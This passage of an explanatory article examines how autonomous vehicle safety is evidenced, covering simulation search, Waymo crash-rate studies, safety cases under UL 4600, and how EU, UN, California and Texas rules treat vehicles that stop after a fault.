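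Developers can search for dangerous combinations instead of trying them all. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes looking for near misses in simulated drives that ended safely, then restarting the simulation from those moments with small changes. Many of the near misses turned into failures. This method finds problems faster, but because it deliberately picks the most dangerous moments, the share of runs that fail is a poor guide to how often a car would fail on the road.

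A search also covers only the faults and situations that its designers included. A search through a list of sensor faults would probably have missed the Cruise crash, which combined a collision between other road users with a tracking error and a map error.

Road testing includes surprises, but measuring how often rare ones happen takes a very long time. If harmful events happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 3. Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in San Francisco might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a new design does better than that, an operator would need 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take between ten months and almost nine years to cover that distance. The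 software would probably change many times in that period, and each major change would make the earlier miles less relevant.

### What crash rates show

Ordinary crashes are common enough that researchers can compare their rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in eleven types of crash. Its human benchmark combines police reports and state mileage figures with an estimate of unreported crashes. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano and his colleagues work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage for its cars.

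In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, released a more independent comparison as a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion non-motorway miles driven by humans in the same areas and years.

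Companies report minor bumps that other drivers don't, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
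| Causing a nonfatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Waymo rear-ends another vehicle | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another vehicle rear-ends Waymo | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

A sudden stop is most likely to cause a crash in which the car is hit from behind, and driverless cars' advantage over human drivers is smaller and less certain for these crashes. But the figures contain no evidence that unnecessary braking made them more common than they are for human drivers.

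The Waymo study provides almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would average only about 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of having none over that distance.

Injuries fell partly because nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's cars may also have driven on easier roads, since nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven relatively few miles. These results apply only to Waymo, because other operators don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

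Insurance evidence supports the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a Waymo-published study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for the overall driving population and 90% lower than for newer cars with driver assistance. Later figures reported by Quartz (2026) cover more than 220 million miles up to March 2026 and put serious or fatal injury crashes 94% below the human rate.

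These studies are good evidence that Waymo's whole service, including its driving software, remote staff and fallback, crashes less often than human drivers on the roads it uses. They don't show that the fallback contributes to this. At the rates in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about 406 crashes in 100 million miles and Waymo 128. If fallbacks caused 20 of those 128 crashes and prevented only five others, they would add 15 crashes overall, even though Waymo's total would still be far below that of human drivers.

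To separate the two, researchers would need to know why each car had stopped. Jang compared driverless and human-driven cars across all US operators, using a language model to sort the crash descriptions. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the driverless car was standing still at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Driverless cars may tend to stop in awkward places, or they may stop because another driver comes too close. The language model classified the crash type correctly only about 74% of the time.

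Tow records are also a misleading measure of severity. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the driverless car was towed, and 159 after which the other vehicle was. This is probably because operators collect any car that can't resume driving by itself, even if it is barely damaged.

Crash rates also leave out delayed ambulances, the subject of the federal regulator's letter, and they can miss the danger of a rare event that stops the whole fleet. In 50 million miles, a fleet has many separate chances to have an ordinary crash, but those miles cover only a few years in a few cities, so they may not include an earthquake that stops every car at once. If a city has a severe earthquake once every 30 years on average, a fleet has about an 85% chance of driving there for five years without one. It could have a very good crash record even if an earthquake would leave hundreds of its cars blocking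 the streets.

### Safety cases

No single test covers all this, so developers increasingly combine their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each.

For a robotaxi that loses its lidar on a city street, the main claim might be that stopping in its lane creates no unreasonable risk. That could rest on four smaller claims:

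- The car detects the loss within a fifth of a second, according to fault-injection tests.
- It can stay in its lane without lidar until it stops, according to track tests.
- Drivers behind can usually avoid it, according to simulations and road data.
- Remote staff answer within two minutes, according to the operator's records.

Setting out the argument this way makes it easier to criticise. The fourth claim may be true on every ordinary day but not in a blackout, so a reviewer can ask what happens when 500 cars need help at once. A safety case can still leave out a hazard that neither its writers nor its reviewers think of. If a case defined success as reaching the kerb, for example, it would have missed the danger of a person under the car.

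UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, helped write it. Under the standard, developers should consider faults and departures from the operational design domain (ODD), explain how the vehicle detects and responds to them, and argue that driving in a degraded state is acceptably safe. The standard doesn't prescribe a fallback manoeuvre or set a maximum crash rate.

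UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the vehicles are in service. In the example, the operator would track how long remote staff take to answer. If the wait regularly passed two minutes, the operator would have to improve the service or revise the argument. Tracking the wait could reveal a growing backlog before anyone crashed.

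### What authorities accept as proof

Regulators in Europe, at the United Nations and in two US states with some of the largest robotaxi services ask for different kinds of proof. The table compares what they require before and after a car reaches its minimal risk condition (MRC).

| Rules | Main proof before service | After the car has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An authority assesses the safety concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle | Someone or something must confirm that the cause has gone before the car restarts |
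| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Safety case, safety management system and tests | Monitoring in service; the April draft didn't require a report of an MRC in an unsafe place |
| California | Safety case and a minimum test mileage | Reports of immobilised cars, and duties towards first responders |
| Texas | State authorisation, based partly on the operator's own statement | Emergency response plan |

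The EU regulation comes closest to setting a numerical target. Its indicative figure is one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Showing from road data alone that a system meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the same calculation as before. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on simulation and argument, and the authority has to judge how far to trust them.

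The new UN rules also centre on a safety case. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that they must use credible simulation, track and road tests. Regulation 185 doesn't depend on a driver who can take over, unlike UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 cars on motorways. Regulation 185 also covers buses and lorries.

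The regulation isn't yet binding because the United Nations notice allows objections until late January 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a parallel set of rules, under a separate agreement, takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

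According to GlobalAutoRegs, the June text changed the requirements on fallback and data recording, so the final version may have narrowed the reporting gap that SAE pointed out in April.

California gives more attention to what happens after a stop. Its Department of Motor Vehicles approved new rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main duties. Operators must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, which are some of the figures needed to estimate the harm fallbacks cause. They must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials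 close off an emergency area, operators have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it.

That last rule works only if the car can still drive. A car with failed steering can't follow the order, however quickly the operator sends it. The operator's plan for first responders must therefore also explain how to remove a vehicle from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

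The state's test mileage is weak evidence by comparison. A car manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to launch a service. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a car would average about 0.2 police-reported crashes in 50,000 miles, so a system only as safe as a human driver would have about an 80% chance of finishing each phase without such a crash. The mileage can expose a very bad system, but most of the proof has to come from the safety case. If problems appear later, the department can restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in.

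Texas requires less proof in advance. Its 2026 rules require emergency response plans, introduce state authorisation and strengthen oversight, EMS1 reports. The law behind them, Senate Bill 2807, makes the operator state that its vehicles can achieve an MRC if the automated driving system fails. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway could arguably count as having achieved one, and the operator doesn't have to show how long the car would stay there or how often other vehicles would hit it.

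Suppose an operator reports that all of its 1,000 fallbacks last year ended in an MRC. Under a rule that counts only whether the car reached an MRC, every fallback succeeded. But if other drivers hit ten of the stopped cars, and only five of the fallbacks prevented a crash, the fleet had five more crashes than it would have had without them. To detect this, a regulator would have to track each car until it left the road and estimate whether it would have crashed if it had kept driving.
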